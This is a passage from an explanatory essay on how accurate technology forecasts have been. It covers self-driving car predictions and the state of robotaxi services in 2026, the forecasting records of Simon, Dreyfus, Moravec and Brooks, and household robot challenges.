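| Chris Urmson, 2015 | Builder | His son will not need to take a driving test | Late 2019 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, 2015 | Chief executive of Tesla | "Complete autonomy" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| BI Intelligence, 2016 | Analysts | 10 million self-driving cars on the road | 2020 | Depends on the definition |
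| Steven Shladover, 2016 | Engineer at Berkeley | Cars can drive themselves everywhere, in all conditions | About 2075 | Open |
| Ford, 2016 | Carmaker | A high-volume car without a steering wheel works as a taxi | 2021 | Missed |
| John Zimmer, 2016 | President of Lyft | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | 2021 | Missed |
| John Krafcik, 2018 | Chief executive of Waymo | Enough new cars for a million trips a day | 2022 | Missed |
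| Elon Musk, 2019 | Chief executive of Tesla | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |

Nine of the twelve forecasts were too early. Brin's came true only if rides with a safety driver count. Waymo began offering those to volunteers in Phoenix in 2017. BI Intelligence, the research arm of Business Insider, counted any car that could steer, brake and accelerate with limited help from its driver, a definition that ordinary driver assistance may have met.

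Some of these claims were closer to plans than forecasts. Urmson told a TED conference that his eldest son, then 11, could take a driving test in about four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure" he never did, according to MyJoyOnline. ITPro's *Self-driving cars will be on the roads by 2020* treated this partly as a joke and partly as a goal of making the cars mainstream by then. Krafcik's figure of a million rides a day was the capacity of the up to 20,000 cars that Waymo planned to buy from Jaguar. In 2026 Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. That is about 71,000 a day, or a fourteenth of Krafcik's figure.

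Ford and Nissan were typical of their industry. Rodney Brooks charted the dates that industry executives had given for self-driving cars by March 2017. In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (Brooks, 2023), he found that every date that had passed by then was wrong, and that companies had already withdrawn some of the predictions. He thinks that technology enthusiasts were used to software spreading quickly and assumed that driverless cars could simply replace human drivers on unchanged roads. Past changes in transport, such as railways and motorways, needed new infrastructure.

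On the whole, the analysts predicted no better than the builders, though IHS forecast a wait of eleven years when most executives forecast five or fewer. Journalists often repeated the industry's dates. A Guardian article in September 2015 said readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. Treating such articles as separate forecasts would count the industry's optimistic predictions twice.

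### What groups of engineers expected

People at the 2014 Automated Vehicles Symposium, a conference for engineers, researchers and officials, were much more cautious than the executives in the table, who gave timelines of one to seven years. A survey asked them when they would trust a fully robotic taxi to take their children to school. More than half said 2030 at the earliest, which was sixteen years away. A fifth said not until 2040, and about one in ten said never.

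However, the survey asked about trust, which may come years after a working product. The closest test is Waymo's teen accounts, which are open to passengers aged 13 and over in eight cities, according to UA.News. A parent still can't send a seven-year-old to school alone in a Waymo, so the cautious majority has been right so far about younger children.

In 2012, expert members of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, made the bolder prediction that self-driving cars would make up as much as 75% of the vehicles on the road by 2040. That date is fourteen years away, but the forecast would require replacing most of the world's cars as well as making the technology work.

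Shladover had worked on automated driving at Berkeley since the 1980s, and his research programme ran a platoon of automated cars on a San Diego freeway in 1997. He gave the 2075 date in a 2016 article for Scientific American and thought full automation might come sooner, but not by much. His prediction was for a car that could drive anywhere a person can, in any weather, while Ford's was for a taxi that would operate in limited areas, so both could have been right.

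### Why early success misled

Google's founders challenged Thrun's team to complete ten 100-mile routes without human help, and the team finished all ten by late 2010. By the rule of thumb used earlier for towel folding, 1,000 miles without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that a car fails less than about once every 330 miles. The evidence is weaker than that, because the team could retry a route until it succeeded. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have a crash with an injury about once every 265,000 miles.

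Common situations cause most of a new system's failures, and engineers encounter those situations first. In an invented example, a car has one serious failure every 1,000 miles and must get down to one every million. It has 27 types of fault that the engineers don't yet know about, in three groups of nine, plus some even rarer ones that together cause one failure per million miles. The car drives 10,000 miles a week, which was Google's testing pace according to The Next Web (2016), and the engineers fix each fault as soon as they see it.

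| Faults | How often each one appears | Average time until all nine have appeared | Failure rate once engineers fix them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Once per 10,000 miles | 3 weeks | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| Uncommon | Once per 100,000 miles | 28 weeks | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Rare | Once per million miles | 283 weeks | 1 per million miles |

After about 28 weeks the engineers have removed 99% of the failures. Finding the last nine faults takes more than five years, although someone who extended the earlier trend would expect the work to be finished within months. Each tenfold improvement takes ten times as much driving as the one before.

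By March 2016 Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in six years, according to SXSW, the festival where Urmson spoke that month. A fault that appears once per million miles has a chance of

$$e^{-1.3} \approx 27\%$$

of never appearing in that distance. Two or three of the nine rare faults in the example would probably still have been unknown.

The team must then show that the car is good enough. The rule of thumb from towel folding gives the distance it must cover without a failure:

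$$\frac{3}{1/1{,}000} = 3{,}000 \text{ miles} \qquad\qquad \frac{3}{1/1{,}000{,}000} = 3{,}000{,}000 \text{ miles}$$

At 10,000 miles a week, the first test takes about two days and the second, which is three million miles long, takes almost six years. If the car fails once during the second test, the required distance rises to about 4.7 million miles, which takes about nine years. A car that only just meets the standard has a 5% chance of driving three million miles without a failure, so a car has to be much better than the standard to be likely to pass.

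In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated that because deaths are so rare, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without one to show that it was at least as safe as American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A larger fleet shortens all these times. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, it takes about five days to cover the distance that takes 283 weeks in the example. But a company can't easily run such a fleet until its cars are good enough to carry passengers. Engineers can also use simulators and staged tests, although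 these cover only situations somebody has thought of.

The example is too optimistic, because engineers do not always fix a fault after seeing it once. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses, and International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that regulators are investigating whether the repair worked. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) describes another recall, of nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026, after some drove into closed roadworks. In November, three more did so on one freeway.

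Experience can also mislead an engineer about the order of events. In 2016 Urmson expected self-driving cars to reach freeways first because they were easier, then wide boulevards and finally busy city streets, according to Gizmodo Australia. Waymo carried the public on city streets for years before it opened freeways to passengers in November 2025. Freeway driving is probably easier most of the time, but a car whose software can't handle a situation can't safely stop in a fast lane, so the rare failures are more dangerous.

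### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is far ahead of its American rivals. It operates in 15 metropolitan areas according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), but 13 according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The counts may differ because Waymo groups some neighbouring cities together. Those areas include San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, but its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

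Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Yet on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering roadworks. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). A car can therefore have a much better average safety record than human drivers and still handle certain situations badly enough for a regulator to restrict it.

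Amazon's Zoox uses a vehicle with no steering wheel. It serves the public in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas and has carried more than a million riders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). In Santa Monica and Atlanta it carries only employees and their friends and families. Popa (2026) reports in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* that federal regulators gave Zoox permission in July to charge for rides, with a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year.

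Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September with a small number of its Cybercabs, which also have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified them, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Tesla also runs driverless Model Ys, though some still carried a human safety monitor in October, according to The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026).

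General Motors' Cruise was once ahead of all three. According to Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), it was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024. Anyone who used Cruise to check a forecast about San Francisco taxis in mid-2023 would have seen a success that didn't last.

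### Why remote help makes the outcome disputable

All these services rely on people outside the car. Waymo told Congress in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request to an assistant, who looks at the camera images and offers advice that the car's software can reject. etn.se's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, a Swedish report on the company's answers, adds that the car usually resolves the problem before anyone replies. Waymo had around 3,000 cars at the time, or about forty per assistant on duty, though not all would have been driving at once.

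Waymo says its staff have never steered a car remotely on the road. Tesla lets its staff take control at up to ten miles an hour as a last resort, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. Brooks describes gig workers who earn about $20 for small physical tasks, such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed that Waymo's cars depended on human staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but many sent requests for staff to confirm what they should do. The requests came in faster than staff could answer, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

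Whether Waymo counts as driverless depends on what a forecaster meant by the word.

| What "driverless" might require | Waymo in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nobody sits in the driver's seat | Met |
| Nobody steers from a distance | Met, according to Waymo |
| Nobody advises the car | Not met |
| The car can go wherever a person can drive | Not met |

Few forecasters in 2015 said which kind of self-driving car they meant. Brooks thinks that "self-driving" originally ruled out remote control, and that most people pictured a car their family would own but now picture a taxi service. Under a strict definition, one could argue that the promised technology hasn't arrived, though a passenger in a car with no driver would probably disagree.

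Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and four other companies refused to tell Senator Edward Markey how often people intervene to help their cars. Markey (2026) argued that the refusals raise questions about how autonomous the cars are. The engineer Missy Cummings told Wired that the figures would show how far away truly autonomous vehicles are. The companies call the figures trade secrets, and they could be, since a rival could use them to judge how mature the technology is. Without these figures, an outsider can't tell whether the cars need less help each year or the companies are hiring more helpers.

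### Direct experience and commercial incentives

Carmakers' executives, like start-up founders, had investors to impress with early dates. Shladover and the academics at the 2014 symposium had less to gain from predicting them. That fits the idea that incentives, rather than a lack of knowledge, produced much of the executives' optimism. But Zimmer and the heads of the carmakers had not built self-driving systems themselves, so inexperience could also explain their errors.

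Urmson's forecasts are more helpful because he was a builder throughout, while his employer and circumstances changed.

| When | His position | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Head of Google's project | Mainstream in four and a half years | Far too early |
| March 2016 | The same, a month after a crash | Three to thirty years, depending on where you live | Slightly early at the near end, otherwise open |
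| 2019 | Head of Aurora, his own company | A few hundred or a few thousand driverless vehicles within five years | Right: Waymo had about 700 cars in 2024 |
| 2021 | The same | Aurora launches driverless trucks in late 2023 | Launched in spring 2025 |

In February 2016 a Google car hit a city bus, the first accident that was the project's fault (Korosec, *Google at SXSW*, 2016). A few weeks later Urmson gave his much wider range, which The Next Web took to mean a wait of up to thirty years in some places (*Great Techspectations*, 2016). The timing suggests the crash made him more cautious, but he was also answering a different question, about where the cars would arrive first. He still worked for Google, so leaving the company can't explain the change.

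His 2019 forecast was modest and correct even though he had a new company to promote. The forecast he got wrong was about his own trucks. This fits Jørgensen's suggestion about software developers, that expertise helps most when people are judging work they aren't involved in. But Aurora gave its date while raising money from investors, and four statements by one man aren't enough to tell whether the date reflected the planning fallacy or a sales pitch.

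Krafcik also became more cautious while still in the job. In November 2018, eight months after the announcement about a million trips a day, he said that self-driving cars would take decades to become widespread and would always have some limits. In January 2021, a few months before he stepped down, he told the Financial Times that the work was "an extraordinary grind". Ford became more cautious after it replaced its chief executive. In 2019 the new one, Jim Hackett, said the company had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive, which is easier to admit when a predecessor made the promise.

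Musk's predictions didn't become more cautious with experience. In July 2025 he said that Tesla would probably offer driverless rides to half the US population by the end of the year, but it fell far short. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, said in October 2026 that Cybercabs would reach Dallas the next month. They did so on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). An engineer should be good at forecasting his own launch a month ahead, especially in a city where the company has run driverless cars since April, so this success is little evidence of how well he can forecast ten years ahead.

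### Famous failures are a biased sample

Nine misses out of twelve is not the industry's error rate, because people remember these forecasts for failing and critics have made lists of them. Successful forecasts attract less attention and are less likely to be listed. For example, Brooks notes that Waymo said it would go from five major cities in 2025 to ten in 2026, and it has since passed ten.

The 2009 roadmap and the 2014 survey are better evidence, because their organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Their forecasts differ, however. Those in the roadmap, which was partly a bid for funding, were much bolder than those of most people at the symposium.

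Other well-known predictions were too pessimistic. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to reduce to rules for a computer. Within six years, Google's cars were driving on public roads in California. Levy and Murnane were observers rather than robot builders, and their prediction can't be scored because they gave no date.

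## Four individual records: Simon, Dreyfus, Moravec and Brooks

Some people wrote enough about the future of machines for others to check their judgement. Herbert Simon wrote some of the first AI programs, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks built robots, and Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher who did neither. Brooks has the most useful record because he published a long list of dated predictions and has reviewed it every year.

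### Simon's twenty years

In 1956 Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had a program, the Logic Theorist, that could prove theorems in mathematical logic. In a speech the next year, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion. His 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do.

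Both dates were far too early. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years after Simon's date. No machine could do all human work in 1985, and none can now.

Simon was a builder when he predicted chess progress, because he, Newell and Shaw were writing a chess program. He was at most an adjacent expert on machines that could do all human work, since nobody had built anything like that. He made a large error in both cases.

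Simon had a fair idea of the order in which machines would master tasks, but he put the dates much too early. In the same book, he expected people to keep their advantage longest at work in rough, irregular surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment. Computers did master chess long before robots could tidy a room.

### Dreyfus against the field

Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND also published in 1965, reviewed research on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. It found quick early success followed by much slower progress in all four. Dreyfus compared the field's claims of progress to those of a man who climbs a tree and says he is getting closer to the moon. He concluded that AI on digital computers might be near its limits.

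Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) assessed Dreyfus's paper in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They regard him as an intelligent outsider with no expertise in AI, which makes them all the more impressed by how much he got right. He correctly expected the optimism of 1965 to fade, and he understood why ambiguous language would give computers so much trouble.

Armstrong and his colleagues think Dreyfus went wrong mainly by pushing his predictions to extremes. Digital computers later beat every human at chess and produced understandable translations, because researchers found methods he hadn't foreseen. Dreyfus himself lost a chess game to an MIT program in 1967. He later denied having said that such things were impossible, but Armstrong and his colleagues judge him by his 1965 paper, which strongly suggests a limit to what computers could do. Since they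 wrote, language models have made that suggestion look worse.

Dreyfus gave no date for the end of the stagnation, so nobody can score his timing. His expectations were much more accurate than Simon's for the twenty years after 1965, but over sixty years Simon's belief that digital computers could do these things has held up better.

Dreyfus got his best results by taking an outside view, using earlier AI projects as his reference class. Any careful reader could have done the same. But Armstrong and his colleagues point out that people in 1965 had good reason to ignore him, since outsiders who contradict a whole field are usually wrong.

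### Moravec's generations of robots

Moravec, who built the Stanford Cart's successor as well as working on the Cart, calculated his dates from computing power. He estimated that a computer needs about 1,000 MIPS (1,000 million instructions per second) to match the image processing in a human retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retinal tissue that does this work, so a computer to match the brain would need

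$$1{,}000 \times 75{,}000 = 75 \text{ million MIPS}$$

He rounded this up to 100 million and asked when computers that powerful would be cheap enough to put in a robot. In his book *Robot* and an article for Scientific American, both published in 1999, he described four generations of robots, a decade apart. The table shows scores for the first two, along with an earlier forecast from *Mind Children* that used a lower estimate of the brain's computing power.

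| Moravec's forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A $10 million supercomputer has the computing power of a human brain | 2010 | Met, on his estimate of the brain |
| Mobile robots as big as people do simple chores such as vacuuming, dusting and taking out the rubbish | 2010 | Missed; the products on sale did single chores |
| Robots with the computing power of a mouse's brain learn from experience and training | 2020 | Missed as a general-purpose product, though laboratories had robots that learned |

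Moravec was right about the computers but too early about the robots, much as Kott and Perconti's forecasters did better on information technology than on vehicles and weapons. He could use the trend in computing power to estimate when the hardware would be affordable, but not when anyone would know how to program it or how to make a hand that lasts.

Brooks used animals as milestones too, and his dates are much later.

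| | Moravec (1999) | Brooks (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 2020 | No earlier than 2030 |
| Monkey (Moravec) or dog (Brooks) | 2030 | No earlier than 2048 |
| Human adult (Moravec) or six-year-old's understanding of people (Brooks) | 2040 | Not before 2050 |

The milestones aren't identical, since Moravec was thinking mainly of computing power and learning, while Brooks wanted a machine with a continuing existence in which every day is different. Even so, two people who had spent decades building mobile robots disagreed by at least ten years about when a robot would match a mouse.

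### Brooks's list of dates

Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the cleaning robots, and began building humanoids at MIT in 1992. Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, observed that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He published dates for self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. The dates take three forms:

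- "No earlier than" a year means that the event will not happen before that year.
- "By" a year means that it will have happened by the end of that year.
- "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050.

He sometimes combined them. For example, he expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040.

The driving list and the robotics and AI list together contain 32 items. Some items have more than one date, so there are 39 dates to score. The table counts them according to the tables and comments Brooks had published by July 2026.

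| Form | Dates | Right | Wrong | Disputed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier than | 28 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| By | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not in my lifetime | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A year with no qualifier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The four correct "by" dates were not hard tests, so this record is less impressive than it looks. Three were about academics and journalists noticing the limits of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Brooks dated one of those "by 2017", but he published it on January 1, 2018, and said it was already happening. The fourth was about the next big thing in AI, and whether it came true is debatable.

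Brooks did less well on his other deadlines. Five of them, each for a particular machine or service, have been settled, and he got two right. He expected a conversational agent with a long memory to be in use in 2025, and now says that was too optimistic. The other four come from his space list. He was right that a private company would fly people to the edge of space by 2018 and that an American rocket would carry people into orbit by 2021. He was wrong that a second company would do so by 2022 and that tourists would be making short space flights more than once a week by 2026.

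In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been "a little too optimistic". Many readers in 2018 had thought he was very pessimistic, and some took offence when he said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Electric cars made up less than 8.5% of sales in 2025.

### Why "no earlier than" is easy to satisfy

A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the technology arrives before the given date, so Brooks doesn't improve his record by being precise. If a capable household robot goes on sale in 2045, forecasts of "no earlier than 2027" and "no earlier than 2044" would both be right, but the second would be far more useful to someone planning a care home. A forecaster could get a perfect record by predicting "no earlier than next year" for almost everything.

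Brooks didn't do that, and he set many of his dates well after the ones companies were promising. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) also questioned some of his own successes. He had predicted that freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars would come no earlier than 2021, and garages where cars park themselves no earlier than 2023. He later realised that nobody was working on either idea, and asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that they wouldn't happen for a while. He changed his rating of the freeway lane prediction to too optimistic, even though it was technically right.

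A Brier score for these dates depends on the unstated chance, $q$, that he gave to an event arriving before his date. Suppose $q$ was the same for all 18 "no earlier than" dates that are settled or disputed. If $k$ of those events arrived early, his score is

$$B = \frac{(18-k)\,q^2 + k\,(1-q)^2}{18}$$

One event arrived early by his own admission. Waymo's taxi service makes it two if it counts.

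| Assumed chance of an early arrival | Score if Waymo doesn't count | Score if Waymo counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| 2% | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| 10% | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| 30% | 0.112 | 0.134 |

All these scores are much better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. But Brooks barely beats the 0% row, which is the score for saying that nothing will arrive early. The predictions also overlap. If driverless taxis are slow to reach one city, they will be slow to reach ten and fifty, so one correct belief counts as three correct predictions.

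Brooks doesn't always take "no earlier than" literally. In July 2026 he wrote that his dates of 2030 and 2035 for home robots on sale were "in real danger", because no laboratory had demonstrated such a robot. But slow progress makes it more likely that he was right to say the robots wouldn't be on sale before those dates. He seems to think of the dates as roughly when the robots should arrive.

If his dates are treated as best guesses, most were too early. Eleven of the "no earlier than" years in the two lists ended before 2026, and by his own strict definitions, eight of those events still haven't happened. The three that have happened were changes in what investors, researchers and journalists thought about AI.

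### The driverless taxi that may have come early

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Brooks (2025) admitted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. Rather than mark the prediction wrong, he created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but differ from what companies had promised.

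He gave two reasons. Waymo's cars sometimes need advice from remote staff, which reduces the savings from having no driver. The cars are also less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. In August 2026 Brooks complained that a Waymo had dropped him somewhere other than his house, even after he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. His rides may have made him stricter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), a Cruise taxi he was riding in froze in the middle of a junction, in the path of an oncoming car.

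A commenter in a Hacker News discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), objected that Brooks's standard was so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Brooks had cited reports that the cars needed help every mile or two. The commenter had heard from friends that the cars went more than a hundred miles between interventions, and suspected that Brooks would find a reason not to accept even a thousand.

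Brooks objected to remote staff before Waymo succeeded. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) includes a January 2019 comment that a driverless taxi must have no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), he refused to count Waymo's service in a suburb of Phoenix because it still had remote overseers.

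However, the 2018 item doesn't mention remote staff, and advising a car is not obviously the same as operating it. Brooks has also applied two rules that are hard to reconcile, since he now accepts remote help in his forecast about fifty cities, which looked safe whether or not such help was allowed. If he had accepted it for the 2032 forecast too, he would have lost his main reason for not marking that forecast wrong. A neutral judge might still side with him because the cars can't stop just anywhere, but that is a much weaker defence.

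Another commenter in the same discussion suggested putting the predictions on an independent forecasting site such as Metaculus. That might also have caught a small discrepancy in the date for a first, more limited driverless taxi service, which is "no earlier than 2022" in the 2020 and 2021 scorecards but 2021 in those from 2022 onwards. Brooks says he has never changed the original text, so this is probably a copying error, and it makes no difference under his strict definition.

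### What Brooks didn't see coming

Brooks predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2022, all the candidates he could see came out of deep learning, including transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. He wrote that he would probably have to give himself a bad grade if nothing else emerged. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023), he thought researchers were converging on combining neural networks with older, symbol-based AI.

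Large language models then became the next big thing, and he marked the prediction correct. He admits he had no idea it would be them and was lucky with the date. But language models are deep learning, so by the standard he set in January 2022, he should have given himself the bad grade.

Brooks has admitted to setting only one "no earlier than" date too late. He predicted that venture capitalists would not see the need for more than deep learning before 2021, but later decided that many had seen it sooner. He blames his frustration with investors at the time. The mistake is consistent with Shanteau's list, since he was predicting people's behaviour.

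SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised Brooks more. It had flown 46 times in the eight years before his predictions, and by January 2026 the total was 582, which he calculates as growth of 38% a year. He had not forecast Falcon 9's launch rate, so this didn't count as a miss. He chose his questions partly to counter what he saw as excessive hype, so his list is a good test of whether hyped technologies arrive late, but it can't show how often he would fail to predict the rapid growth of something with little hype.

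Brooks tries to limit such mistakes by predicting only in fields he knows something about. At the end of 2017, with Bitcoin above $12,000, he almost predicted when it would fall to $200, but left the forecast out because he had no expertise in the subject. He now thinks that was wise. But he interprets the rule generously. He builds cleaning and factory robots, but he also makes predictions about self-driving cars, which are close to his field, and about rockets and electric car sales, which he follows as an observer.

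In July 2026 Brooks retired the long tables and settled seven dates early, five of them in driving and robotics. For example, he ruled that before 2028 no robot would be helping frail people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, because nobody had reliably demonstrated a robot doing even one. That leaves 19 open dates across all three lists, none before 2030. He will also review five newer predictions about the decade to 2036. These will be harder to score. One, for example, is that robots in use will still have "pathetic" dexterity compared with human hands.

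### Rethink Robotics

Brooks was more hopeful about robots as a company founder. In 2008 he founded Rethink Robotics, then called Heartland Robotics, to make factory robots that ordinary workers could train without writing code. In *Robotics*, an undated set of slides from his time as the company's chairman, he compared this with the arrival of personal computers, which let office workers automate their own tasks. He argued that the world had overestimated robots in the past and was still underestimating them.

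Rethink delivered thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots to factories, starting in 2012. At least some were durable. One Sawyer in Oregon had run for 35,236 hours, or about four years nonstop, when it shut down in late 2025. But sales were lower than the company had hoped, and Rethink closed in October 2018 after a planned sale of the business fell through.

The slides gave no sales target or date, so Brooks's optimism about Rethink can't be scored like his predictions. The robots did go on sale, but the business still failed, and an engineer who can build a working machine doesn't necessarily know how many people will buy it.

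Brooks published his cautious list in January 2018, nine months before his company Rethink closed. The list didn't cover sales of factory robots, the subject he knew best and had invested the most money and effort in. He may judge other people's projects more soberly than his own, though one company's failure is too little evidence to be sure. Urmson was similarly right about the industry but wrong about his own trucks.

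### What four people can prove

These four records are a biased sample, like the famous forecasts about self-driving cars, because people remember Simon for being so wrong and Dreyfus for being partly right. Three of the four men were builders, and they answered different questions in different decades, so their success rates are not a reliable basis for comparing builders and observers in general.

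A few cases can still refute a sweeping claim. Simon built AI programs, but his chess prediction was off by thirty years, so building them is not enough to make someone good at predicting their progress. Nor does building robots always make people more optimistic than everyone else, since many readers found Brooks's dates pessimistic.

The four also used different methods. Moravec extended a trend in computing power, while Dreyfus and Brooks looked at how slowly earlier technologies had advanced or spread. Dreyfus and Brooks did better over the first decade or two, which may support the outside view. But both were sceptics about heavily hyped fields, and sceptical forecasts look accurate for as long as progress is slow. Dreyfus didn't foresee the methods that eventually dealt with ambiguous language, and Brooks didn't foresee language models even after the paper behind them had appeared.

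## Household and humanoid robots

Benjie Holson works with Brooks at Robust.AI, a company that makes wheeled robots for warehouses. In September 2025 he set fifteen household tasks for robots and called them the Humanoid Olympic Games. The games were partly a forecast, because he looked for tasks just beyond what robots could do. Companies completed most of them within about three months.

### The fifteen tasks

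Each of the five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs) had a bronze, a silver and a gold task. To win a medal, a general-purpose robot had to do the task without human control in an uncut video at normal speed. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken.

| Task | Why Holson thought it was hard | Result by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull open a self-closing door and go through (gold) | The robot must hold the door with another limb or move fast | Done |
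| Turn a sock inside out (silver) | It must put a hand in and pinch the fabric from inside | Done |
| Make a peanut butter sandwich (silver) | It must hold a knife firmly enough to scoop and spread | Done |
| Use a key (gold) | It must shift the key in its grip, line it up precisely and turn it | Done, but not with one hand |
| Peel an orange (gold) | Its fingertips must be both strong and precise | Done only with a tool, which broke the rules |
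| Hang up a dress shirt (gold) | Buttons are hard, and a strong hand must fit inside a sleeve | Not done |

Holson published dates for only two of the fifteen tasks. He expected a robot to get through a door with a round knob by December, and IHMC Robotics, a research group in Florida, won the medal for that task in October. He predicted that the dress shirt task was three to ten years away, which could still be right.

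Holson described his mistaken schedule afterwards, in an interview for Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He recalled expecting some bronze tasks to take a month or two, silver and gold ones to follow over the next six months, and the hardest to take a year to 18 months. People don't always remember their own forecasts accurately, but he had published his reasons in September, so readers can check where his thinking went wrong.

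### A medal needs only one success

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (22 December 2025) showed robots doing ten of the fifteen tasks within the rules, plus the orange task with a metal tool. News reports usually give the total as eleven, but the company doesn't count the orange as a success. A Sunday Robotics robot rolled matched socks, and IHMC had already opened the door, which brought the total to twelve.

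The robots were far from reliable. On average they succeeded on 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. If each attempt is independent, a robot with a 52% success rate has a good chance of succeeding at least once in five tries:

$$1 - 0.48^5 \approx 97\%$$

A robot that fails almost half the time can easily produce a winning video. Companies were able to give laboratory demonstrations sooner than Holson had expected, but the results are much weaker evidence about when anyone will have a reliable prototype.

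### Learning from demonstration

Physical Intelligence's engineers used *learning from demonstration*, rather than written instructions, to train a robot to turn a sock inside out. In this method, a person operates the robot by remote control and a neural network learns to copy her. The operator usually moves a second pair of robot arms, which the robot mirrors, or wears a virtual reality headset and holds controllers. She repeats the task hundreds of times while a computer records the camera footage and the arms' movements.

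In its simplest form, training adjusts the network to make its movements as close as possible to hers:

$$\min_\theta \sum_t \left\lVert \pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t \right\rVert^2$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors record at moment $t$, and $a_t$ is the movement the operator made at that moment. The function $\pi_\theta$, called a *policy*, turns observations into movements, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

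Copying works well as long as the robot stays in situations like those in the demonstrations. If its grip slips and the sock falls into an unfamiliar shape, the robot has no good example to copy. Its next movement may make things worse, and errors can build up.

Physical Intelligence used a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Such a model usually begins as a network trained on text and pictures from the web, which gives it some ability to recognize objects such as socks. According to *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, Physical Intelligence builds on Google's freely available models, while its competitor Generalist builds models for robots from scratch. Physical Intelligence then trains the model on recordings of robots doing many different jobs, and finally fine-tunes it on demonstrations of the intended task.

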